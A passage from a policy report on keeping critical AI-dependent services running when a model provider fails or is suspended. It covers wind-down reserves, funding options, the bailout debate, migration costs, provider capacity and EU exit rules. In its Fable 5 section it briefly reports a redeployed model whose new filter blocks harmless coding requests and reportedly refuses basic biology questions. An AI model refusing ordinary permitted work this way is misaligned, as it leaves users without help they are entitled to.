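The operator can slow the decline by limiting who can use the model and what it can do. If it closes public sign-ups and serves only hospitals and banks whose identity it has verified, most potential attackers lose their access. It can also switch off features that the critical functions do not need, such as browsing the web or running code, since each one gives attackers another method of attack. A small security team would still have to be on call throughout, with the authority to suspend an account or stop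 the model.

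## Paying for the wind-down

Someone has to pay for the chips, electricity and security team while the frozen model stays in service. Large banks already estimate how much cash they would need during resolution. AI providers could use the same method, but their costs and income follow different patterns from a bank's.

### How banks estimate the cash they need

Under 2019 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC expect the largest US banks to make two estimates. The first, covering the weeks before a failure, is how much cash each important subsidiary would need to survive at least 30 days of severe stress, assuming it cannot freely borrow from the rest of the group.

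The second covers the period after the parent company files for bankruptcy. For each subsidiary that will keep operating, the bank adds up wages, rent, and payments that must go out before matching payments come in. It then adds the largest shortfall the subsidiary could run up before its cash flow settles. Several banks say in their public plans that they keep about six months of working capital in the subsidiaries that run shared services.

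The estimate for the period after bankruptcy also helps managers decide when to file. If the group's cash falls close to that amount, the parent should file while it still has the money. Builder.ai, by contrast, filed after a lender had taken most of its cash.

### Why an AI provider's needs differ

The main danger for a bank is that depositors will withdraw their money. Insured depositors have little reason to, because the FDIC would repay them from a fund that banks pay into, and a solvent bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve against its loans. An AI provider has neither deposit insurance nor such a lender, and it loses income when customers leave, even though they withdraw no cash.

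That income is much less certain than the spending it has to cover. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. That was less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue and about 2% of the $475 billion or more it had promised to cloud companies.

Serving the model is expensive, but the cost falls as users leave. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about $400 million a month. A receiver who loses half the users can give up roughly half the chips, if the rental contract allows it.

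Long computing commitments look like the biggest problem. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of them in seven contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. In Chapter 11, Anthropic could reject contracts it no longer needed, so the reserve would have to pay only for the chips still in use. Outside bankruptcy, the commitments remain due in full, and no realistic reserve could cover them. A solvent developer ordered by the government to switch off its main model might therefore need to file for bankruptcy to afford an orderly wind-down.

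Lenders with claims on the chips can raise the cost further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, points out that smaller infrastructure companies are borrowing billions against chips, data centres and future lease payments (Schiff, 2026, *No AI company is too big to fail*). AI chips lose value quickly, and during the bankruptcy stay these lenders can ask the court for payments to make up for that loss. If a lender also has a claim on what customers pay, the receiver needs the lender's consent or a judge's approval to spend that money.

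### Calculating the reserve

The wind-down reserve has to cover whatever customers do not pay for:

reserve = running costs over the wind-down − revenue still collected + transfer costs

Transfer costs include exporting customers' data and helping them test a replacement.

Suppose a provider needs six months to close. Its fixed costs, mainly engineers, security and a minimum set of machines, are $200 million a month. At full use, it also has variable costs of $400 million a month and revenue of $500 million a month. All its users remain in the first month, five-sixths in the second, and so on down to one-sixth in the last. The table shows the rounded results in millions of dollars.

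| Month | Users remaining | Costs | Revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 533 | 417 | 117 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 467 | 333 | 133 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 333 | 167 | 167 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 267 | 83 | 183 |
| Total | | 2,600 | 1,750 | 850 |

The provider needs $850 million before transfer costs. If those came to $150 million, the reserve would be $1 billion.

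The gap grows every month even though total costs fall, because fewer users are left to share the fixed costs. The customers who take longest to switch are the most expensive to protect. If all users could leave in three months, with two-thirds remaining in the second month and one-third in the third, the gap would be only $400 million. Shortening switching times in advance would save the provider money and protect the hospital.

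Customers may also stop paying because they dispute their bills or want to cover their own losses. If half the revenue goes unpaid, the provider collects $875 million and the gap roughly doubles to $1.725 billion. Each user now costs more to serve than they pay, so the receiver would want to cut off those who don't pay. The plan should specify which critical users the receiver must keep serving even if they don't pay.

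Late payment also increases the reserve a provider needs. If every customer pays in full but a month late, the provider's shortfall reaches $933 million at the end of the sixth month, before the last $83 million arrives. A reserve of $850 million would run out about five days into that month. This is why banks estimate their largest shortfall at any point during the wind-down as well as the total.

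The example assumes a struggling company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers, so a wind-down with that margin could pay for itself for months. But an insolvent provider would probably have cut its prices or lost its best customers already. Profitability can also change fast. Tully reports that Anthropic earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, including research, in the last quarter of 2025, and just over two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. A price war could reverse that gain just as quickly.

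### What the leading labs could afford

Anthropic had well over $100 billion on hand even before it went public in November. It reported an $80 billion loss for the first half of the year, but its cash flow was positive, and Tully attributes most of the loss to a non-cash charge on convertible notes. A regulator watching for financial trouble should therefore look at cash rather than reported losses.

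OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

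Investors have also become more cautious. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It reversed its decision to stop supplying models to Cursor. Its expected computing bill has grown from $600 billion in a February target to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

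Even so, a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the spending rate forecast for 2027. Either lab could set aside the $1.725 billion in the harsher example using less than 2% of what it holds. A much larger provider might need several times as much, but could still afford it today. Setting the money aside would be far harder once investors had stopped funding the company and lenders had claims on its remaining cash, so a reserve requirement should take effect while the labs can still raise money easily.

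### Who should provide the money

| Source of money | Who bears the loss | Weak point in an AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own ring-fenced reserve | Shareholders, then creditors | A reserve set in good times may be too small |
| Letter of credit or insurance | The bank or insurer | It may have lent to AI companies too |
| Industry fund | Other AI companies | Several members may fail together |
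| Customers' prepayment | Customers | They may be short of cash themselves |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Politicians may refuse to pay |

A provider's own reserve is the simplest option, but the provider has to actually set the money aside. US states used to let financially strong coal companies promise to restore mined land without setting anything aside. Coal prices then fell, and three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had promised $411 million in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million.

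An AI provider should therefore put its reserve in a separate trust that lenders cannot claim, and invest it in short-term government debt rather than anything tied to the AI industry. It should do this early, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes reverse transfers made shortly before a filing. If the provider borrows at 9% and the reserve earns 4%, holding $850 million has a modest net cost of $42.5 million a year.

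With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the receiver on demand, then tries to recover the money from the failed provider. ICANN accepts these letters from new domain registries. The bankruptcy stay normally doesn't block payment, because the money belongs to the bank. The letter should let the authority draw the full amount if the bank declines to renew it, since banks are most likely to decline just as the provider gets into trouble. Insurance also spreads the loss, but an insurer may dispute the claim for months, while the receiver needs cash the week the provider fails.

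In a slump, the provider's bank may be in trouble for the same reason as the provider. Schiff lists banks, insurers and pension funds among those financing the AI expansion, often through structures that hide who would bear the losses. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 11 June 2026 would have a Treasury research office collect data on financial companies' holdings of AI-related debt and shares, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The Financial Stability Oversight Council would then publish a report on how an AI shock could spread. An authority could use the data to reject letters of credit from banks too exposed to AI.

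#### An industry fund

New Consensus's takeover plan includes a Digital Stability Fund, modelled on the fund behind US deposit insurance. Designated AI companies would pay premiums based on risk, with the highest premiums for those with the most debt, the most dangerous models or the worst safety records. A tax on high-end chips and large training runs, with exemptions for small-scale research and education, would also help pay for the receiver and the public computing utilities.

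Charging the industry in advance is fairer than charging taxpayers afterwards, but there are few companies to charge. Deposit insurance covers thousands of banks, most of which do not fail in the same year. Perhaps six AI providers would pay into this fund, and they share suppliers, investors and customers. If three failed together in the harsher version of the example, they would need about $5.2 billion. Six members paying $100 million a year each would take almost nine years to save that much. In a slump, when the fund would need more money, companies would also buy fewer chips, so the tax would raise less.

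New Consensus gives no rates for AI companies. For a parallel bank fund, it expects a 0.05% surcharge on the largest banks' deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, but that would require at least $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all US banks hold.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury as soon as it takes over a failing financial group, and later charge other large financial companies for whatever the group's assets don't cover. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the long wait to build up a fund, but the surviving AI companies would have to pay during the slump.

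#### Customers and taxpayers

Hospitals and banks could prepay for several months of service. If they paid the provider directly, they would risk becoming creditors, like Builder.ai's customers, so the money should go into an escrow account that only a receiver can use. But the customers the plan is meant to protect would then bear the cost, and a small hospital may not have three months of fees to spare. Kahn reports that Anthropic is moving business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending in return for discounts. These contracts make income steadier, but the receiver would still have to collect the payments.

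Public money is the only source that doesn't depend on the AI industry or its lenders. The UK government used it to keep Carillion's services running. The safest form is a capped loan to the receiver that covers only critical functions and is repaid before other debts. Shareholders would gain little from such a loan, though creditors might benefit if it helped the service sell for a higher price.

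A combination is probably most sensible. In the example, the provider would put $850 million in trust, and a bank with little exposure to AI would issue a letter of credit for the other $875 million in case customers did not pay. A public loan would be available only if both ran out.

### The bailout dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. A government guarantee would have made it cheaper to borrow money to buy chips. Friar withdrew the remark after a public outcry, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Sam Altman denied wanting government guarantees and wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*).

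Later that month Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats the two remarks as the quiet start of a bailout campaign. Axios calls Friar's remark "misunderstood", and Sacks could simply have been defending policies that favour AI.

The question came up again in August 2026, when Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relates his question to the nearly $2.4 trillion that large technology companies have committed to spend on AI. Schmid was worried about the whole economy rather than about hospitals losing access to a model.

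Democrats have since hardened their position. The resolution that Casar and Waters introduced on 29 October opposes "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" for companies made insolvent by an AI crash, and calls for support to "all harmed Americans instead" (Casar, 2026, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse*). Waters is expected to chair the House Financial Services Committee in the new Congress (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*). In mid-November Schiff wrote in the Wall Street Journal that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout if the technology sector collapsed. He plans to introduce a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

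### Whether anyone would believe a refusal

There are good reasons to take these promises seriously. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, and that OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in a state that does not decide elections. AI is also unpopular, and a crash would weaken the claim that the technology is indispensable. New owners could reuse much of the computing equipment. But Leicht thinks companies benefit from merely seeming too big to fail, because it reassures investors and makes governments more reluctant to withdraw support.

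Leicht's point about reusable equipment doesn't help the hospital. A data centre can stand empty for six months until a new tenant arrives, but the hospital can manage for only two days without its note-writing software. In the example, if the government refused all help to a provider with no reserve, the service would stop in the first month. The government could prevent that for $850 million, but investors who expected it to pay would keep lending too cheaply.

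Events in March 2023 suggest that a government that promises no bailout may still protect a failed firm's customers. On the morning of 12 March, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen ruled out rescuing the owners of Silicon Valley Bank but expressed concern for its depositors. That evening the government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. New Consensus cites the guarantee as proof that "no bailout" is a myth. That is only partly fair, since the shareholders lost their money and the FDIC later charged larger banks for the cost.

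A wind-down reserve makes it much easier to refuse the owners a bailout, because customers can still leave in an orderly way. Congress should therefore pair any no-bailout resolution with a reserve requirement, and make clear that paying a receiver to run a critical function for a fixed period is not a bailout. The House resolution, read literally, might forbid such a payment, even though the payment could protect some of the "harmed Americans" the resolution is meant to support.

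The reserve would do much less to reduce pressure from lenders. If an AI crash threatened banks and pension funds, as Schmid and Schiff fear, ministers might want to rescue a provider even after all its hospital customers had moved to competitors. Only limits on how much the financial system lends to AI companies would address that, though the Warren-Blumenthal bill would at least show how much it has already lent.

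## Moving dependent users to another provider

A wind-down reserve pays to keep the old model running while its users move to another provider. Users don't have to move if a buyer takes over the whole service, as at Character.AI. If no buyer appears, each hospital and bank has to rebuild its service on another provider's model.

### What an AI user has to rebuild

When a bank fails, the FDIC can transfer its deposits to another bank over a weekend, and depositors' cards usually still work on Monday. Deposits are sums of money that every bank records in much the same way, but AI users have no such balance to transfer. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge summaries, for example, depends on both a model and a good deal of work that the hospital and its software vendor have tailored to that model.

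The prompt is the most obvious part. The vendor may have spent months adjusting the instructions it sends with each patient's notes, adding a sentence every time the model left out a dose. Another model may follow these instructions too literally or ignore them. Some customers also pay to fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. The tuned weights normally stay on the developer's systems and wouldn't work with a different model, so the customer has to fine-tune the new provider's model on the same examples.

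Stored data can make switching harder too. Many applications search a hospital's documents using an index built with one company's software, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. Another company's software produces different numbers, so the vendor must process every document again. Providers also use their own formats for letting a model call outside tools, such as the hospital's record system.

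Testing and approval often take the longest. Clinicians need to check the new model's drafts against real cases, and a bank has to measure how many legitimate payments the new model would block. If US regulators have cleared a diagnostic tool as a medical device, the vendor may need new clearance to replace the model inside it, unless the regulators approved such a change in advance.

### What past migrations have cost

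No frontier provider has failed, but AI developers regularly retire old models, and these retirements provide evidence on moving between models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim matched 5,139 of these changes to an official retirement and had two people check a sample of 300.

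Kim estimates that 82% of the moves away from models that have been shut down came after the shutdown date. The median move was 39 days late. Not all of the applications that moved late had visibly broken. Among the late moves that checkers confirmed as genuine, 40% repaired a fault and 45% were planned changes with no fault mentioned. In about 8% of confirmed moves, the software had hidden the failure from its users. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A note-writing tool that failed this way would be more dangerous than one that stopped working.

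The changes to the code were mostly small, but they grew quickly with the complexity of the application. Kim gives these medians:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Calls tools or acts as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Searches stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

These figures probably understate the work an insolvency would cause. Only 8% of the moves went to another provider. Most went to a newer model from the same company, which would not be an option if the company had failed. The line counts also leave out testing. Fewer than 5% of the programmers' descriptions mentioned a test suite, but a hospital would have to test a replacement more thoroughly.

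Longer notice seems to help. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, and about 13% of moves away from it were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of those moves were late. But 97% of moves from one of OpenAI's image-reading models were late despite 183 days' notice, and Kim found programmers who had learned of a retirement only from an error message. An authority should therefore check that critical users have started to move, because a notice may go to the email address of a contractor who has since left.

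In the week after three of the Claude retirements, programmers made fixes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate. That supports the worry that three hundred hospitals switching providers at the same time would compete for the same engineers.

A careful business can do much better than the average GitHub project. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint first removed models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It dropped two more that could not reliably produce the output format its software needed, and others that were too slow or not clearly as accurate. The team used an automatic grader to judge accuracy, and graded a sample of answers by hand to estimate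 how often that grader was wrong.

The main replacement, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answered about 10 percentage points more questions correctly than the old model on Verint's own test set, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16 points. The old prompt worked "surprisingly well", and attempts to improve it brought no clear gain. But Verint needed a second replacement model for customers who upload files. The test set had only 51 questions, and the system answers from supplied documents, so its answers are easier to check than a clinical judgement. The old model was also small and about two years old, so almost any recent model had a good chance of beating it, whereas a hospital that lost the best model available could not count on an improvement.

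Prompts do not always work as well on a different model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used software to improve prompts for chess puzzles and then tested each prompt on other models. The prompt that most helped the model it was written for, a small Gemini model, made five of the seven others worse. Another model's prompt improved all seven of the others it was tested on. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that moving one company's application to newer models took significant effort even with a good test set, and that the application's prompts grew from a few lines to a page. A vendor can't know in advance how well its prompts will transfer, so it has good reason to test a second model before the first one fails.

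Changing models mid-conversation seems to matter less. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the worst switch on a question-answering test lowered the score by about 0.04, and another raised it by the same amount. Switches within one model family made almost no difference.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

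Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing for company lawyers, and customers received no notice.

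Users of the suspended models could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models, which *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night were still available. People using the chat app could pick another model from a menu, but companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically had more to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) advised them to look for every tool that might still send requests to the suspended models, including through a cloud company. It also warned that their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules might require a review before they switched.

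Still, this was a mild test, because hardly anyone can have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and the models people had used the week before were still running. The same order against a two-year-old model would have caused far more damage if no related model was still available. It might also have stopped the provider's foreign engineers from working on the model.

The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then on the three big cloud platforms. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, according to DW. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane. In a letter, the Commerce Secretary made no commitments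 to customers and reserved the right to restore the controls "should circumstances change", without saying what change would be enough.

Fable 5 also behaved differently after it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique behind the order more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now also refused basic biology questions. A company that had tested Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July. Contracts and exit plans should treat a model that returns after a suspension as a new version.

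### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military had much longer. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Before the break, an official had promised "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

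At that point no other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology. It allowed exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and required units seeking one to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes the memo as limiting exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

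The deadline then slipped from 27 August to 2 September and, after a second memo in April, to 29 September (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors also had to find out where they used Claude. This was difficult, as it would be for a hospital, because software companies build on each other's products and a user may not know which model a product uses.

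Users who replaced the model also had to replace tools they had built with it. Air Force Times (2026), carrying a Reuters report from March, gives the example of Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One contractor's chief executive estimated that recertifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch because they expected the two sides to settle.

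The work went faster than that estimate. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's general AI portal on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

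Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He also said it was a mistake to have relied "solely" on one model, whoever made it. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

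The quality of the replacements is harder to judge. Michael said users of Maven liked the new version of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had publicly attacked Anthropic and had reason to call the move a success. The Pentagon has released no test comparing the old and new systems.

An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If Anthropic wins, some agencies and contractors might have to consider moving back to it.

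### Notice and substitutes in the two cases

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | None | Six months, later extended by a month |
| How long users had relied on it | Three days | Many months |
| Substitute | An older model on the same account | Rivals' models, after approval and rebuilding |
| Outcome | Back after 19 days, with stricter filters | Gone after about seven months |

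The suspension in June did little lasting harm because a substitute was already connected. A hospital that had kept Opus 4.8 as a tested backup could have switched within minutes, even on a Friday evening. But that backup would have been useless if Anthropic itself had failed, because the same company supplied both models under the same contracts.

The Pentagon had no substitute ready from another company and needed just over seven months to switch, so six months was slightly too short by the notice test. It had no gap in service because it could extend its own deadline while Claude kept running. An insolvent provider's users could not do that once the reserve ran out. The Pentagon also had money, leverage over its suppliers and three rival developers eager for its business, so an ordinary hospital with a similarly complicated system should expect to need longer.

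### Whether the other providers have room

A user can finish all this preparation and still find that the new provider is full. Suppose the failed provider served a share *s* of total demand, so the survivors served 1 − *s*. If all its users move at once, the survivors' load rises by:

increase in load = s / (1 − s)

For a share of 30%, that is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. Such a share is realistic, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together earn nearly 90% of the revenue from selling API access to models, according to Menlo Ventures figures in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"*.

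Let *c* be the survivors' spare capacity as a fraction of their present load. The share of the displaced demand that they can take on is:

share absorbed = c(1 − s) / s

With spare capacity of 20%, this gives 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.3, or 47%. The other 53% has nowhere to go. The result depends heavily on how large the failed provider was:

| Failed provider's share | Rise in the others' load | Share absorbed with 20% spare |
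|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | All |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 40% | 67% | 30% |

If the surviving providers can handle 20% more than their current load, they can take all of the failed provider's users only if it had no more than a sixth of the market. The 20% is an assumption, because providers do not publish their spare capacity. It could easily be lower at busy hours, and Anthropic's short-term purchases of computing suggest that it sometimes has no spare capacity.

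The calculation is also pessimistic in some ways. The failed provider's chips would still exist, and their owners would want to rent them out. If a receiver keeps the old model running for three months, users can leave gradually and the survivors can take over chips as they become free. The survivors could also use computing that they normally spend on research. If a third of a company's computing serves customers, moving a tenth of the rest to customers would add capacity equal to 20% of its customer load. The survivors' spare capacity would double to 40%, and they could absorb 93% of the displaced demand instead of 47%.

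That would take at least a few days, because engineers have to install the model and test it on the new machines. It would also slow the company's research, and the company might refuse to accept that delay for customers it never sought. The shortage would be worst if a sudden order stopped all of a large provider's models and left its chips unusable because of a legal dispute.

### Who should have priority

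Even a serious shortage of capacity need not affect the critical functions. Suppose these make up a tenth of the displaced demand, or 3% of the whole market. Surviving providers with 20% spare capacity have room for 14% of the market, more than four times what these functions need. After taking them on, the providers could still accept about 41% of the remaining displaced demand.

Without a rule, spare capacity at other providers goes to whoever signs first or pays most. An advertising company can sign a contract in an afternoon, while a public hospital may need weeks to complete its purchasing process. An authority should therefore give critical functions priority over other new customers, at the provider's normal price.

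The order in which critical functions receive capacity should depend on when harm begins. The bank in the earlier example can go without fraud screening for only four hours, so it needs full capacity before the hospital, which can wait two days. But the hospital takes 90 days to switch, so it needs a small amount of capacity for testing from the first morning. If the authority made the hospital wait for the bank to finish, the delay would harm patients three months later.

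Making room for a displaced hospital might slow service for the new provider's existing customers, who have done nothing wrong. It seems reasonable to slow or downgrade uses such as a recipe chatbot for a few weeks. But a hospital that has already paid for standby capacity should keep it, even if another hospital that did not prepare urgently needs it. Otherwise, hospitals would have little reason to pay for a backup.

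Under a US federal telecoms scheme from the 1980s, organisations such as hospitals and emergency services can register their most important lines in advance, and phone companies must repair those lines first. A similar scheme for AI could attach a priority code to an account before any crisis. The authority would need to audit the codes, since software vendors would have an incentive to claim that their services are critical.

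### Exit rules in the European Union

EU law already regulates parts of this process. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must plan for the supplier's failure and for a decline in its service quality. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data and operations to another supplier or bring them in-house. Firms must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

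The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The contracts must also give the firm access to its data, in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. DORA never mentions language models, but it defines technology services broadly enough to cover a model that a bank uses over the internet. These requirements come close to what an AI living will needs from users. For example, a bank's compliant plan for fraud screening would name a second model that the bank had already tested.

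DORA has two large gaps. It covers only finance, so the hospital has no such duty. The transition period is only a contractual promise, and an insolvent American developer could reject the contract in bankruptcy court.

The EU's Data Act is broader in that it protects customers in any industry. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 to "data processing services", which include most cloud computing. A provider may require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must normally complete the switch within a further 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. The provider must continue the service throughout the transition and keep the customer's data available for at least 30 days afterwards. From 12 January 2027 the Act bans charges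 for switching.

A model offered through a large cloud platform probably counts as a data processing service, since the definition covers services that give access to shared computing resources the provider can scale up and down. It is less certain that every specialised AI application counts as one. Some of the Act's rules also do not apply to services built mostly to one customer's specifications.

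The customer can take its data, including its inputs and outputs, but not the provider's trade secrets. The hospital would get its prompts and training examples but most likely not its tuned weights. Only providers of basic infrastructure have to help customers reach similar results with the new service, so a model developer has no duty to make a rival's model write similar summaries.

The Data Act's main limit is that it lets customers leave a provider but doesn't entitle them to stay until they are ready to move. It therefore does little for a hospital whose provider goes bankrupt or receives an order at 5:21 on a Friday. It could still help beforehand, because a hospital that can export everything cheaply has less excuse for never testing a second provider.

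### Windsurf and the duty to accept users

These rules assume that another provider will take the customer, but a developer can refuse. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Claude was the favourite model of Windsurf's programmers, and Anthropic, its main supplier, sold a competing coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice.

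Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that computing capacity was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, offered Gemini at a discount and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through that July.

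The case was a commercial dispute between companies that could protect their own interests, but the same motives would apply after a provider failed. A surviving developer might refuse a medical-software company because it competes with the developer's own medical product or because a rival owns it. In a shortage, the developer could also claim to lack capacity, which outsiders would find hard to check.

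Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan use Windsurf as an example in arguing for a rule of "AI neutrality", according to Vanderbilt Law School. Under the rule, a developer that sells access to outsiders could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality. That would stop a developer from using a customer's ownership as an excuse, at least if nothing else distinguished the customer. The rule would not create capacity, and a developer could still turn away new customers if it refused them all. Neutrality might also conflict with giving hospitals priority, unless the law made clear that hospitals and advertisers are not similar customers.

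Under British energy law, when an electricity supplier fails, the regulator can appoint another to take over its customers, but only if the new supplier can do so without significantly harming service to its existing customers. The new supplier can recover its extra costs through a levy on the industry. The regulator used this power for more than two dozen suppliers during the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022. When Bulb failed, it had more than 1.5 million customers and was too big for this method, so the government funded a special administration instead.

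A narrow duty of this kind would make sense for AI. It would apply to critical functions, last for a fixed period, and let the developer charge its normal price and refuse users who broke its safety rules. But switching would take longer than it does for electricity, which is the same from any supplier. Even if an appointed AI provider gave the hospital an account on the first day, the hospital would need three months to check the drafts.

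### Going back to people

Some users could return to doing the work themselves. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon staff who had used Claude to search large data sets had in some cases gone back to Excel. An official called the shift wasteful, but the work could continue.

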